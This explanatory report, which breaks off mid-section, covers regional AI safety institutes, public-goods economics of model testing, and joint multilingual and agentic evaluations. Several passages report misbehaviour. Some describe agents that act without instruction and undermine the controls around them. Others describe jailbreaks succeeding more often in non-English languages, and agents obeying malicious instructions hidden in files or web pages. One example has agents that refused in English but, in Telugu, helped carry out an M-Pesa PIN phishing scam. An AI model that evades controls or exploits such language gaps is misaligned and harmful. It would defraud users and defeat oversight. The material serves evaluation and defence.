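# Arguments for regional AI safety infrastructure and their relation to international coordination

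## What is regional AI safety infrastructure, and which regions have it?

Regional AI safety infrastructure consists of the institutions, trained staff, computing power, tests, standards and reporting channels that a region uses to examine and limit the risks of AI systems. A region here means a group of neighbouring states that act together, such as the European Union (EU), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) or the African Union. Governments and researchers in several parts of the world argue that their region needs its own infrastructure, often because they think existing tests and standards neglect their languages, their priorities and the harms they face.

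Individual countries have built most of the testing capacity so far. The main exception is the EU, whose AI Office has legal powers over AI. The bodies in Southeast Asia and Africa are little more than a year old, and they advise, coordinate or do research.

### The parts of the infrastructure

The central institution is usually an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, though several now have "security" or "standards" in their names instead. The US institute is part of a standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), while Singapore's government designated an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University as its institute (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of a ministry.

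Evaluation capacity is the ability to run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, including when someone tries to misuse it. An evaluator decides what to measure (such as whether a model can help someone break into a computer network), chooses test tasks, runs the model on them, scores the answers and checks the detailed results for errors. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) also covers elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings. Elicitation matters because a model given a poorly written prompt can score well below its real ability, and the evaluator may then miss a dangerous skill. Besides automated tests, evaluators do red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps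 a person with a task.

To do all this, an evaluator needs access to the model, skilled staff, computing power and, in some cases, legal authority. Anyone with enough computing power can run a model whose developer has published its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. The US institute has assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. For models that stay on the developer's servers, the US institute works through voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The UK institute had no regulatory powers either when Mohanty and Bharadwaj wrote, but the EU's AI Office could already draw on the AI Act, the EU's law on AI.

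Even established institutes run short of time, computing power, access and expertise. France's national institute has written advice for evaluators in this position. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises that advice. Evaluators should first ask which decision a test would inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only where a signal appears.

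Some standards are agreed methods of measurement, which let evaluators compare results with one another. Others set out what a developer should do, such as how to secure a model. Both kinds need somebody to apply them. In *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*, Ayush (2026) reports that Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, complained in October 2026 that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule). The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* argues that a benchmark is only as useful as the institution that can test models against it.

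Incident reporting and response infrastructure deals with failures after they begin. In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) act without instruction and undermine the controls around them. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the steps run from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting. They include checking that the agent is contained before it resumes work and notifying the government. A region that wanted something similar would need an office to receive the notices, and developers abroad would need a reason to send them. Governments can also handle incidents through channels with each other, such as the one for AI safety and incidents that the US and China agreed to set up in late September 2026.

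### From Bletchley to the Network

The institutes date from the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Before the summit, Mohanty and Bharadwaj write, companies briefed officials on the possible risks of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at the time. At Bletchley, the participating companies committed to independent testing of their latest models. The UK announced its institute at the summit with initial funding of £100 million. The US followed soon after, and Japan launched its institute in February 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt mulls setting up Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

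A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the plan to link these bodies. Ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to develop best practices, share testing resources, exchange findings and jointly monitor specific harms and incidents. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Twenty-seven countries and the EU joined a broader ministerial statement on cooperation. India was one of the 27, as Sahiba (2024) notes in *India's AI Safety Institute*.

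The International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed in November 2024. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), with the UK as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance on best practice, written for outside evaluators.

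The Network has ten members. Four are in Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia), three in Europe (the UK, France and the EU), two in North America (the US and Canada) and one in Africa (Kenya).

China and India are not members of the Network, and neither is any state in Latin America or the Gulf. Singapore is the only member from ASEAN. Germany and Italy signed the statement of intent in Seoul but are represented only through the EU, while France has its own seat and is also represented through the EU. Kenya has a seat although it did not sign the Seoul statement. The EU is the only regional organisation in the Network. ASEAN and the African Union have no seats, so Southeast Asian and African governments other than those of Singapore and Kenya have no direct representative.

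Two of the founding institutes have changed their names, which makes older documents confusing. The UK's AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute. In 2025, NIST turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (MeriTalk, *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*, 2026). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, around the time of an executive order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST gives it tasks well beyond testing, including guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

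The US and UK bodies were in very different condition at the end of 2026. The US centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, that he was opening the UK AI Security Institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries. A government without an institute might accept that offer instead of building its own, which affects whether every region needs one.

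### What people mean by "regional"

Advocates use "regional" for bodies of three different kinds, and the differences affect what such a body can do.

Some AI safety bodies belong to a regional organisation, whose member states created them together. The EU's AI Office is the most developed case. At their Kuala Lumpur summit on 26 October 2025, ASEAN's members declared the establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI Safe (ASEAN, 2025). Its secretariat is to be based in Kuala Lumpur. In January 2026, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, described the network as a platform for cooperation on capacity-building, regulatory preparedness and safeguards (Free Malaysia Today, *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL*, 2026).

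The Africa AI Council resembles this group but fits it less well. It was set up by Smart Africa, an alliance whose board includes 42 African heads of state. The African Union Commission helped select the Council's members but does not run it. Seven of the 15 members are ministers, and the other eight include executives of Google, Microsoft and Orange, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a flattering paid announcement. iAfrica's *Smart Africa Launches Africa AI Council to Drive Continental AI Strategy* (2025) describes the Council as an advisory body. Safety is not one of its six themes, which are infrastructure, data, market, talent, investment and governance. The governance theme does include regulation and standards, so it seems fair to count the Council as safety infrastructure only in part.

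In other cases "regional" describes a national institute that claims to serve other countries as well. India is the clearest example. Sahiba argued in 2024 that an Indian institute could be a bridge between developed and developing nations and could promote safety measures suited to emerging economies. Such an institute would answer to one government, so its neighbours would have no vote on what it tests.

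Regional AI safety infrastructure also includes hubs that universities and civil-society groups have set up without a state mandate. On 28 September 2025, the University of Cape Town and the Global Centre on AI Governance opened the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. The Hub is to work on research, capacity strengthening and policy influence over three years, as Julius (2025) reports in *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*. Jonathan Shock said at the launch that AI safety work had paid far less attention to election disinformation, surveillance and labour markets in Africa than to existential risks. A six-member council announced in October 2026, also without a state mandate, will examine how AI policy affects African democracies. It will advise governments but not regulate, according to iAfrica's *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI's Impact on Democracy in Africa*.

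The table gives the four main regional bodies as of December 2026, with the latest reported step where a body is still taking shape.

| Body | Kind | Start | Role and state | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Office | Body of a regional organisation | At work by June 2024 | Acts as the EU's AI safety institute, with legal powers under the AI Act | Mohanty and Bharadwaj |
| ASEAN AI Safe | Body of a regional organisation | Declared 26 October 2025 | Platform for cooperation; secretariat planned for Kuala Lumpur (January 2026) | ASEAN; Free Malaysia Today |
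| Africa AI Council | Advisory council of an alliance of states | November 2025 | Recommends AI strategy, policy and investment | allAfrica; iAfrica |
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | University and civil-society hub | 28 September 2025 | Research, capacity strengthening and policy influence from Cape Town | Julius |

India, which belongs to neither the Network nor any body in the table, has been slow to build an institute. Its IT ministry announced one in January 2025, on a "hub and spokes" model that would connect the ministry with companies and research institutions, and advertised for a director in May 2026. On 7 October 2026, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI Mission, spoke of an increase in safety projects once the institute, still pending, was formally constituted. Thirteen such projects were already in place by then. In the Pacific,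 Australia has a working AI Safety Institute, which contributed to the Network's guidance, but it is a national body.

### Two meanings of AI sovereignty

Advocates of regional infrastructure often appeal to AI sovereignty. The term can mean ownership of the whole technology, from chips and data centres to models and applications, or a jurisdiction's ability to make and enforce its own choices about AI, whoever built the systems.

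In 2026 S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, spoke of efforts to develop "the entire AI technology stack" at home, which is sovereignty as ownership. He also spoke of a "judicious mix" of measures to preserve strategic autonomy, which is closer to sovereignty as the ability to choose. Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*, which reports his remarks, adds that India still relies on foreign graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. The Africa AI Council's plans lean towards ownership. They put the continent's needs at about 900 megawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030 and $9 billion for data centres, according to THD's *Afrique : un fonds de 2,5 milliards de dollars envisagé* (THD's editor sits on the Council).

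Owning AI does not give a country the ability to test it. According to the Hindustan Times article, no Indian body is dedicated solely to independent testing of the models released to Indian users, whether those models come from Indian or foreign companies. The UK is far less known for frontier AI than the US, but it has what the same article calls probably the world's most capable institute. That institute costs roughly $80 million a year on the Associated Press's figures, which is small compared with the price of a continent's data centres. But testing is only part of sovereignty in the sense of choice. An institute that finds a dangerous model can warn the government and the public, but to keep the model off the market, the government also needs a law and an authority to enforce it.

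## What does a claim that a region needs its own infrastructure have to show?

Arguments for a regional testing centre usually start from a harm, such as a chatbot that gives bad advice in a local language, and end with a demand for an institution. Several steps lie in between. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. Need: some AI risk to people in the region goes unexamined or unchecked.
2. Gap: institutes, developers and governments elsewhere cannot meet the need, or will not.
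3. Level: the region is the right level for the task, rather than a single state or the world.
4. Capacity: the region can do the task with the staff, money, model access and legal powers it can realistically get.
5. Net gain: the gain exceeds the cost, including any harm to international coordination.

All five premises have to be true. If they are independent, an advocate who is 80% sure of each should be only about 33% sure of the conclusion (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice they probably depend on one another somewhat, since a region with capable staff is also better at documenting its needs.

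An invented case shows how a claim can fail. Four neighbouring states share a language, and doctors there find that a popular chatbot gives wrong doses of children's medicine in it. No foreign institute tests for this. None of the states can pay for a testing team alone, but two universities have the linguists and pharmacists, and the harm far outweighs the cost of a joint team. That is a good case for a regional team. Now suppose that an institute abroad offers to add the language to its regular tests for free and publish the results. The danger to children and the region's ability to test are unchanged, but the gap premise is now false. The states would do better to accept the offer and send the institute their pharmacists' test questions.

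A region offered outside help would still have to ask how long the offer will last. The UK has made an offer of this kind, but the US centre's halt in publishing shows that outside help can stop. Such help depends on other countries' budgets and politics, so critics who say that existing institutes are enough also have to show that their help will last.

When one premise fails, the claim often still holds for part of the infrastructure. If the four states could not afford evaluators, they could still run an office that collects reports of wrong doses. It therefore makes sense to check the premises separately for each part.

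Published arguments seldom cover all five. Louisa Tomar's *A case for regional AI governance* (2026), an opinion article in Diplomatic Courier, is fairly typical. It argues that years of global talks have produced principles but few enforceable rules, and that regional bodies can fit rules to local languages, labour markets and levels of digital development. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* is similarly pessimistic about summits and broad multilateral frameworks. Both articles support the gap premise for binding rules but do little to support it for testing, because an institute needs no treaty to test a model, and the Network completed its joint guidance without one. On the level premise, Tomar writes that bodies such as ASEAN "already appear to be better equipped" to build trust and lower compliance costs, but she gives no figures or cases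 and hardly discusses whether they have the capacity. The benefit she describes is mostly a larger and more predictable market, which is a reason for common business rules more than for a safety evaluator.

*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) gives advocates some support for the view that regional infrastructure need not harm coordination. It analyses 327 AI policy documents from ASEAN, the African Union, the G20 and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific Rim economies, and finds that all four bodies prioritise the same ten themes. It describes the regions' approaches as functionally equivalent, meaning that different tools can reach similar outcomes. To address algorithmic bias, for example, APEC uses regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products), while the African Union promises datasets that represent African cultures. If the outcomes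 are similar, regions can use different methods and still cooperate.

But official documents record what governments intend. The study is good evidence that the four bodies agree on which problems matter, but weak evidence that a sandbox and a better dataset reduce bias equally. The gap between intention and result matters even more for safety tests, because two evaluators trying to measure the same ability can get different scores if they elicit it differently.

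### Subsidiarity and the decentralisation theorem

The level premise has the most theory behind it, nearly all of it from economists who study public goods. A public good, such as a published test result, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using.

Subsidiarity is the principle that a task belongs at the lowest level of government that can do it adequately. Arce and Sandler (2002), in *Regional Public Goods*, make this more exact by saying that the body that decides on a public good should cover the people the good affects. This matters because of spillovers, which are the effects of one jurisdiction's action or inaction on people in another. A body that is too small ignores the benefits to outsiders and provides too little, while one that is too large taxes people who gain nothing, and those who do gain tend to vote for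 too much. A body that covers the people affected can count everyone's benefit and expand provision until the last unit costs as much as it is worth to all members together. If a disease threatens five West African states, those five should decide how to fight it. Leaving out states with no stake also makes agreement easier to reach.

These two versions of subsidiarity can give different answers for AI. The first assigns a task to the lowest level that can handle it, whether a state or a region, while matching the decision to the spillovers can move it higher. A model with the same dangerous ability in every country creates worldwide spillovers, so by the second rule a global body should test it, even if a region could do so. By the same rule, the four states affected by the wrong doses in the invented case should decide together.

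Wallace Oates's decentralisation theorem of 1972 compares local governments, each choosing its own amount of a public good, with a central government that supplies the same amount everywhere. *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation* (2016) summarises the result as showing that, without spillovers or economies of scale, local provision "weakly dominates" central provision, which means that it never does worse and sometimes does better. Local provision does better when regions have different preferences, and equally well when they have the same ones. For example, if one region wants tests in ten languages and its neighbour wants four, a central body that covers seven in each gives the first region too little and makes the second pay for more than it wants.

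Each of these conditions turns into a question about the region:

- Do people in the region want something different from what a central body would supply? Jonathan Shock's complaint about neglected African concerns amounts to a claim that they do. Whether models also fail differently across languages is a matter for evidence.
- Do the effects stay in the region? They mostly do for advice in a local language, and they don't for a model that helps people anywhere to attack computer networks.
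- Would a central body save money through scale? Testing a model for a dangerous ability costs about the same whether the result protects ten million people or a billion, so separate regional tests of that ability lose the saving.

The theorem thus gives fair support to regional tests of local problems but little to regional copies of general frontier-model testing. Even the support for local tests depends on Oates's assumption that the centre treats everyone alike. A global institute could test ten languages for one region and four for another. An advocate of a regional body has to explain why the global institute would not do this, perhaps because its staff lack local knowledge or the governments that fund it have other priorities.

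Spillovers alone do not justify central provision either. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) finds that greater spillovers can narrow the difference between central and local provision when local governments choose to spend more than the centre would, because residents then gain more from their neighbours' spending. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, also rejected a simple choice between centralisation and decentralisation. According to *On the optimal allocation of responsibilities*, most models compare only two levels of government, and the paper suggests that an intermediate level may balance local responsiveness with savings from scale. That argument may not extend to groups of states, because it concerns levels within one state, whose government can collect taxes. Arce and Sandler think states are unlikely to give regional organisations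 that power.

Sandler (2006), in *Regional public goods and international organizations*, argues that regional public goods face many obstacles that national and global ones do not. His earlier book with Arce gives examples. By the rule of matching spillovers, the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) was the right body to fight river blindness, but it lacked the means, so the World Health Organization ran the programme. A dominant member can also use a regional body for its own purposes. Arce and Sandler cite the ECOWAS intervention in Liberia's civil war, saying that Nigeria effectively controlled it and that it caused much bloodshed and looting. Governments may also resist a project that would raise a rival's standing.

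They also see an advantage in existing regional organisations. Members who already deal with one another on trade can use the same channels for new tasks, as ASEAN's members did to coordinate over East Timor. An AI body inside ASEAN would start with meetings, staff and negotiating habits that a new group of states would have to build.

States can also form partnerships outside their region. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) argues that middle powers can gain influence through trusted partnerships built on complementary strengths. A state with many skilled evaluators and a distant state with plenty of computing power might suit each other better than two neighbours that lack both. To defend the level premise, advocates of regional infrastructure therefore have to show that the region is a better level than such coalitions, as well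 as better than single states or the whole world.

### How contributions combine

The right level also depends on how the efforts of different states add up. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that the total supply of a public good is not always the sum of what each member puts in. If x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the contributions of n states and G is the amount that all of them enjoy, three simple cases are:

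- Summation: G = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Best shot: G = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Weakest link: G = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

In *Why cooperate?*, Scott Barrett sorts global public goods in much the same way, calling the types aggregate efforts, single best efforts and weakest links.

Finding a dangerous capability in a model used worldwide is close to a best-shot good. Once one team shows that the model can plan an attack on a power grid, and gives others enough detail to confirm it, weaker teams that missed it add nothing. It is then best to concentrate money and skill in one or a few strong evaluators, which favours a global body or the best national institute. Arce and Sandler reach the same conclusion about best-shot goods in general. One of their examples is the Medicines for Malaria Venture, which the World Health Organization, the World Bank, donor countries and foundations fund jointly.

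Everyone would like somebody else to pay for a best-shot good. A review titled *Why Cooperate?*, like Barrett's book, gives the example of a missile system that could divert an asteroid. A capable state would gain from building the system alone, but its leaders would rather another capable state bore the cost. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted that people would free-ride most on best-shot goods and least on weakest-link ones, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. Governments may behave differently from experimental subjects, but the result suggests that governments in a region without an institute will be tempted to use British or American findings without contributing. If they want to contribute, they may do more good by sending money, staff or test questions to a strong evaluator than by founding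 a weak one.

Some best-shot goods matter mainly to one region. Only one laboratory, anywhere, needs to find a cure for malaria, but the people who would benefit most live in the tropics, and drug companies saw little profit in looking for one. Similarly, the most skilled institutes may have little reason to test for a hazard peculiar to one region. The region could still pay an existing institute to run the tests, since, as Arce and Sandler stress, whoever pays for a public good need not produce it. Advocates of a region's own evaluators have to say why that would be worse, for instance because the institute could not learn the local context or would not let the region choose the tests.

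Containing misuse is closer to a weakest-link good. If nine states make companies block requests for help with fraud and a tenth lets a company offer the same model without safeguards, criminals will use the tenth. More effort by the nine achieves little until the tenth improves. Arce and Sandler compare such cases to agricultural inspection, where one country's lax checks let a pest into the whole region. They favour regional bodies for weakest-link goods because a nearby institution can more easily see which states are falling behind.

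That reasoning works for a pest that spreads between neighbours, but a criminal can reach an unsafe AI service on another continent. A regional body can raise standards among its members without blocking that access. Limiting online misuse therefore needs a worldwide minimum standard, which regional bodies can help their members meet. Misuse is not a perfect weakest-link case, though, because a bank with good fraud controls protects its customers even if a foreign AI service has none.

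Rich states can help weak ones, though Arce and Sandler warn that a government may do less if it expects others to fill the gap. The form of the help matters too. During the 1995 Ebola outbreak in Zaire, a few donors sent medical staff and the others sent money to help control it. Lending trained evaluators to a new institute might similarly help it more than a grant would, at least until it has its own staff.

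Incident reports are the clearest example of a summation good in AI safety, since each report adds to what everyone knows. In a pure summation good, one state's contribution can fully replace another's, so each state can leave the work to the others, and too little is contributed overall. Arce and Sandler's usual remedy is a treaty or a multilateral institution. This suggests a shared international collection of reports to which all states have agreed to contribute.

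Reports are not perfect substitutes, however. The thousandth English report of a familiar failure probably teaches investigators less than the first report from a new country. Arce and Sandler describe goods of this type as weighted sums, in which some contributions count for more. The collection should still be international, but a regional office may be the best way to gather reports, because people are more likely to report to an office that works in their language.

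### When a second evaluator is worth its cost

The best-shot model assumes that everybody knows which evaluator is best and that its effort determines the result. In practice, a strong evaluator can miss something that a weaker one finds by luck or by looking in a different place. A second evaluator therefore has some value, which depends on how similar the two are.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that one serious hazard appears each year. If an evaluator finds it, the developer fixes it. Otherwise, it causes harm that costs L. One evaluator already exists and misses the hazard with probability 0.2. A second, equally good evaluator would cost 60 a year.

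If the two evaluators err independently, the chance that both miss the hazard is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The second evaluator therefore cuts the chance of a miss by 0.16 and saves 0.16 × L a year on average. It pays for itself if L exceeds 60/0.16 = 375.

Now suppose that both evaluators use the same test questions and prompts, and that there is a 0.1 chance that both miss the hazard for that reason alone. Each still has a 0.2 chance of missing it overall, so in the other 0.9 of cases each has a 1/9 chance of missing it independently, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The chance that both miss it is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.111. The second evaluator therefore cuts the chance of a miss by only 0.089, and L has to exceed 675 for adding it to be worthwhile.

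| Chance that shared methods hide the hazard from both | Chance that both miss it | Harm above which the second evaluator pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.040 | 375 |
| 0.10 | 0.111 | 675 |
| 0.15 | 0.153 | 1,275 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | Never |

In the last row, every miss comes from the shared methods, so a second evaluator finds nothing that the first does not.

The money could instead go to the first evaluator. If another 60 a year halved its chance of a miss from 0.2 to 0.1, that reduction of 0.1 would be smaller than the 0.16 gained by adding an independent second evaluator, but larger than the 0.089 gained by adding one with a 0.1 chance of a shared miss. The argument from scale, that one large institute is better than two smaller ones, is therefore right only in the second case.

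Two changes make the example more realistic, and both raise the threshold. If a serious hazard appears only once in ten years on average, L has to exceed 3,750 even for independent evaluators. A region that would suffer only 30% of the worldwide harm also gets only 30% of the benefit. With one hazard a year, a self-interested region would pay for an independent evaluator only if the worldwide harm exceeded 1,250, although the world as a whole would gain from one if the harm exceeded 375. If the harm is between those two figures, other countries would have reason to share the cost.

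Duplication is therefore more useful when methods differ, and separate ownership alone does not make them differ. A regional institute that translates a foreign test suite but keeps its prompts and scoring rules will probably miss many of the same problems. It would find more if local doctors and fraud investigators wrote new questions based on cases they had seen.

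## Do AI models fail differently across languages and cultures?

A second evaluator is most useful when it tests what the first one does not, and advocates of regional infrastructure often give language as the clearest example. They argue that developers build and test safeguards mainly in English, so people who use other languages get less protection. A model might refuse to help with a fraud in English but help with it in Swahili, and nobody who tests only in English would notice. Finding such gaps requires testers who know the language. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, make this case for the Global South, where many people use models with safety filters designed in English.

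The best-known early evidence comes from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023), which reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave harmful help with 79% of dangerous requests in low-resource languages (those with little digital text for training and testing AI), compared with under 1% in English. The 79% counts every request that worked in at least one of several languages, so the rate for any single language was lower. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since, so later tests are a better guide to the current gap.

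### The Network's multilingual exercise

Nine of the Network's ten members, all except the US, tested two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 (27B), together in the months up to February 2025. The ten languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for "Model A" and "Model B" without identifying which is which.

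A full set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions or safeguards. Another 148 were about privacy, and 100 each were about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts, although some languages got only part of the set. Singapore's institute ran the prompts, a third AI model graded the answers, and people fluent in each language then graded them again.

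They used three main measures. The acceptability rate is the share of answers that are safe and relevant, the refusal rate is the share in which the model explicitly declines, and the discrepancy rate is the share on which the automated judge and the human disagree. An answer can be acceptable without being a refusal, for instance when a model is asked about pirated software and explains where to find free programs.

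Human graders judged an average of 85.1% of Model A's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of Model B's. Every language scored above 80% on Model A and above 60% on Model B, and all were within roughly 10 to 15% of English. Most scored slightly below English, including Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of training text. On privacy, English scored below some other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8% on Model A and 14% on Model B.

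The gap was much wider for jailbreaks. Japan's institute found that they succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Against the other model, the rates were 33% in Japanese and 23% in English. The Korean team counted 127 cases in which the models really answered differently in the two languages. In 98 of them the attack worked only in Korean, and in 29 it worked only in English. The average gap between French and English was about one percentage point, but both models were 8 to 10 points worse at resisting jailbreaks in French. These results suggest that someone asking ordinary questions in a major language lost little protection, while an attacker had more to gain by switching languages.

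Refusal rates varied by language, model and type of prompt. Both models refused about 60% of prompts in French. In Mandarin, one model refused 44% of the prompts in the largest general set and the other refused 23%. In a smaller Mandarin set on private and sensitive information, they refused 73% and 58% respectively. Most refusals came with reasons or a legal alternative.

The automated judge was least reliable in Japanese, where it disagreed with humans on 18.9% of answers. The figure was 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean, and it was 5% or lower in the other four languages. Japan's graders found 111 unacceptable answers among 800. The judge flagged only 52 of these, and it flagged no acceptable answers by mistake, so anyone relying on it alone would have thought unacceptable answers were about half as common as they were. Across languages,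 the answers it missed usually opened with a warning and then gave harmful help.

Human graders had a different problem in languages the models barely knew. Many Telugu answers passed as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. One model answered Cantonese prompts entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. The Canadian team, which graded Telugu, thought the safest response to most of its prompts would have been to say that the model did not understand the language, but the models hardly ever did this. A high safety score in a low-resource language may therefore partly reflect the model's poor grasp of the language.

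The exercise had other limits. The results come from a single run, and Farsi and Telugu each had only one grader. The graders could also see the automated verdicts, which may have swayed them. Since different people graded different languages, a strict grader could make a language look less safe. For example, French and English graders gave opposite verdicts on similar answers about disabling copyright protection. But Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches with English to real differences between the answers, so grading probably explains only a small part of the gap.

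### The exercise on AI agents

The Network's third joint exercise, after the multilingual one, tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, but only the one on fraud and leakage of sensitive information compared languages. It used English and eight other languages, adding Hindi to those in the multilingual exercise and dropping Cantonese and Malay. Each language had 156 tasks, 77 on fraud and 79 on leakage. The agents worked with simulated tools, such as a mock email program. Model A was a larger model with closed weights, and Model B was a smaller one with open weights. They are different from the models labelled A and B in the multilingual exercise.

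Passing meant something different for each of three kinds of task:

- In 93 tasks the user asked for something malicious, and the agent passed only by refusing outright.
- In 38 tasks the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page that the agent read contained a malicious instruction. The agent passed if it did not carry out that instruction and still did not refuse the user's request.
- In 25 tasks the request was harmless but vague or risky, such as sending a document to one of two people with the same name. The agent passed by finishing safely or asking for clarification.

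The table shows the share of all tasks that human graders marked as passed. The Japanese and Mandarin figures are calculated from Seah and colleagues' results for each kind of task.

| Language | Model A | Model B | Graded by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 57–60% | 24% | Singapore |
| Japanese | about 52% | about 25% | Japan |
| French | 51% | 35% | France |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% | Kenya |
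| Hindi | 48% | 26% | Singapore |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% | Canada |
| Korean | 40% | 20% | South Korea |
| Mandarin | about 39% | about 27% | Australia |
| Telugu | about 33% | about 14% | Canada |

Model A did best in English, but Model B did best in French, and Seah and colleagues see no consistent pattern across languages. Their overall pass rate reflects both safety and skill, though, because an agent fails a harmless task if it can't use its tools and passes a malicious one if it lacks the skill to follow the hidden instruction.

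The malicious requests are a cleaner test because only a refusal counts. Model A refused about 49% of them in English, 44% in Japanese, 41% in Hindi, 33% in Kiswahili, 31% in Mandarin and 22% in Telugu. With 93 tasks, a difference of less than roughly 14 points could easily be chance, so the Japanese and Hindi results are compatible with no gap, but the Telugu result is not. Model B's refusal rate fell from about 33% in English to 13% in Kiswahili, although it refused more often in French than in English.

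Kenya's team wrote ten of the fraud tasks itself. In one, the agent had to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and use a fake link to get a customer to change the PIN for M-Pesa, the company's mobile money service. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu.

The Canadian team also found that hidden instructions worked less often in Farsi than in English on leakage tasks with Model B. The team thought this was probably because the agents were worse at following Farsi instructions, since they often started a harmful task in Farsi but failed to finish it. It expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. If so, agents could be fairly safe in a low-resource language now and dangerous in it two model generations later, so one round of tests would soon be out of date.

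Two AI judges also graded the agents. One disagreed with humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were too strict.

Like the multilingual exercise, this strand used a single run. Some translated tools broke because a name in the task no longer matched the name in the tool. A difference of two percentage points is also only about three tasks. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* describes the main aim as improving testing methods rather than ranking models.

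The cybersecurity strand varied the test settings but kept the language fixed, so it cannot show whether agents are more dangerous in some languages. The UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia gave two open models 40 professional-level hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark and 79 other challenges from InterCode. One model solved about 10% of the Cybench set and 68% of the InterCode set, and the other solved about 8% and 57%. Raising the amount of text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments) made almost no difference. Faults in the test environment appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which made four out of ten attempts fail. A new regional evaluator would need engineers who can find such faults, as well as good linguists.

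### Whether the gap has narrowed

Leading models have closed most of the gap on MultiJail, a well-known older benchmark on which models had given far more unsafe answers in low-resource languages than in English. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated the test on 13 models, which it dates to 2025 and 2026, using 81,900 prompt-answer pairs in ten languages. It compared the rate of unsafe answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese with the rate in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese.

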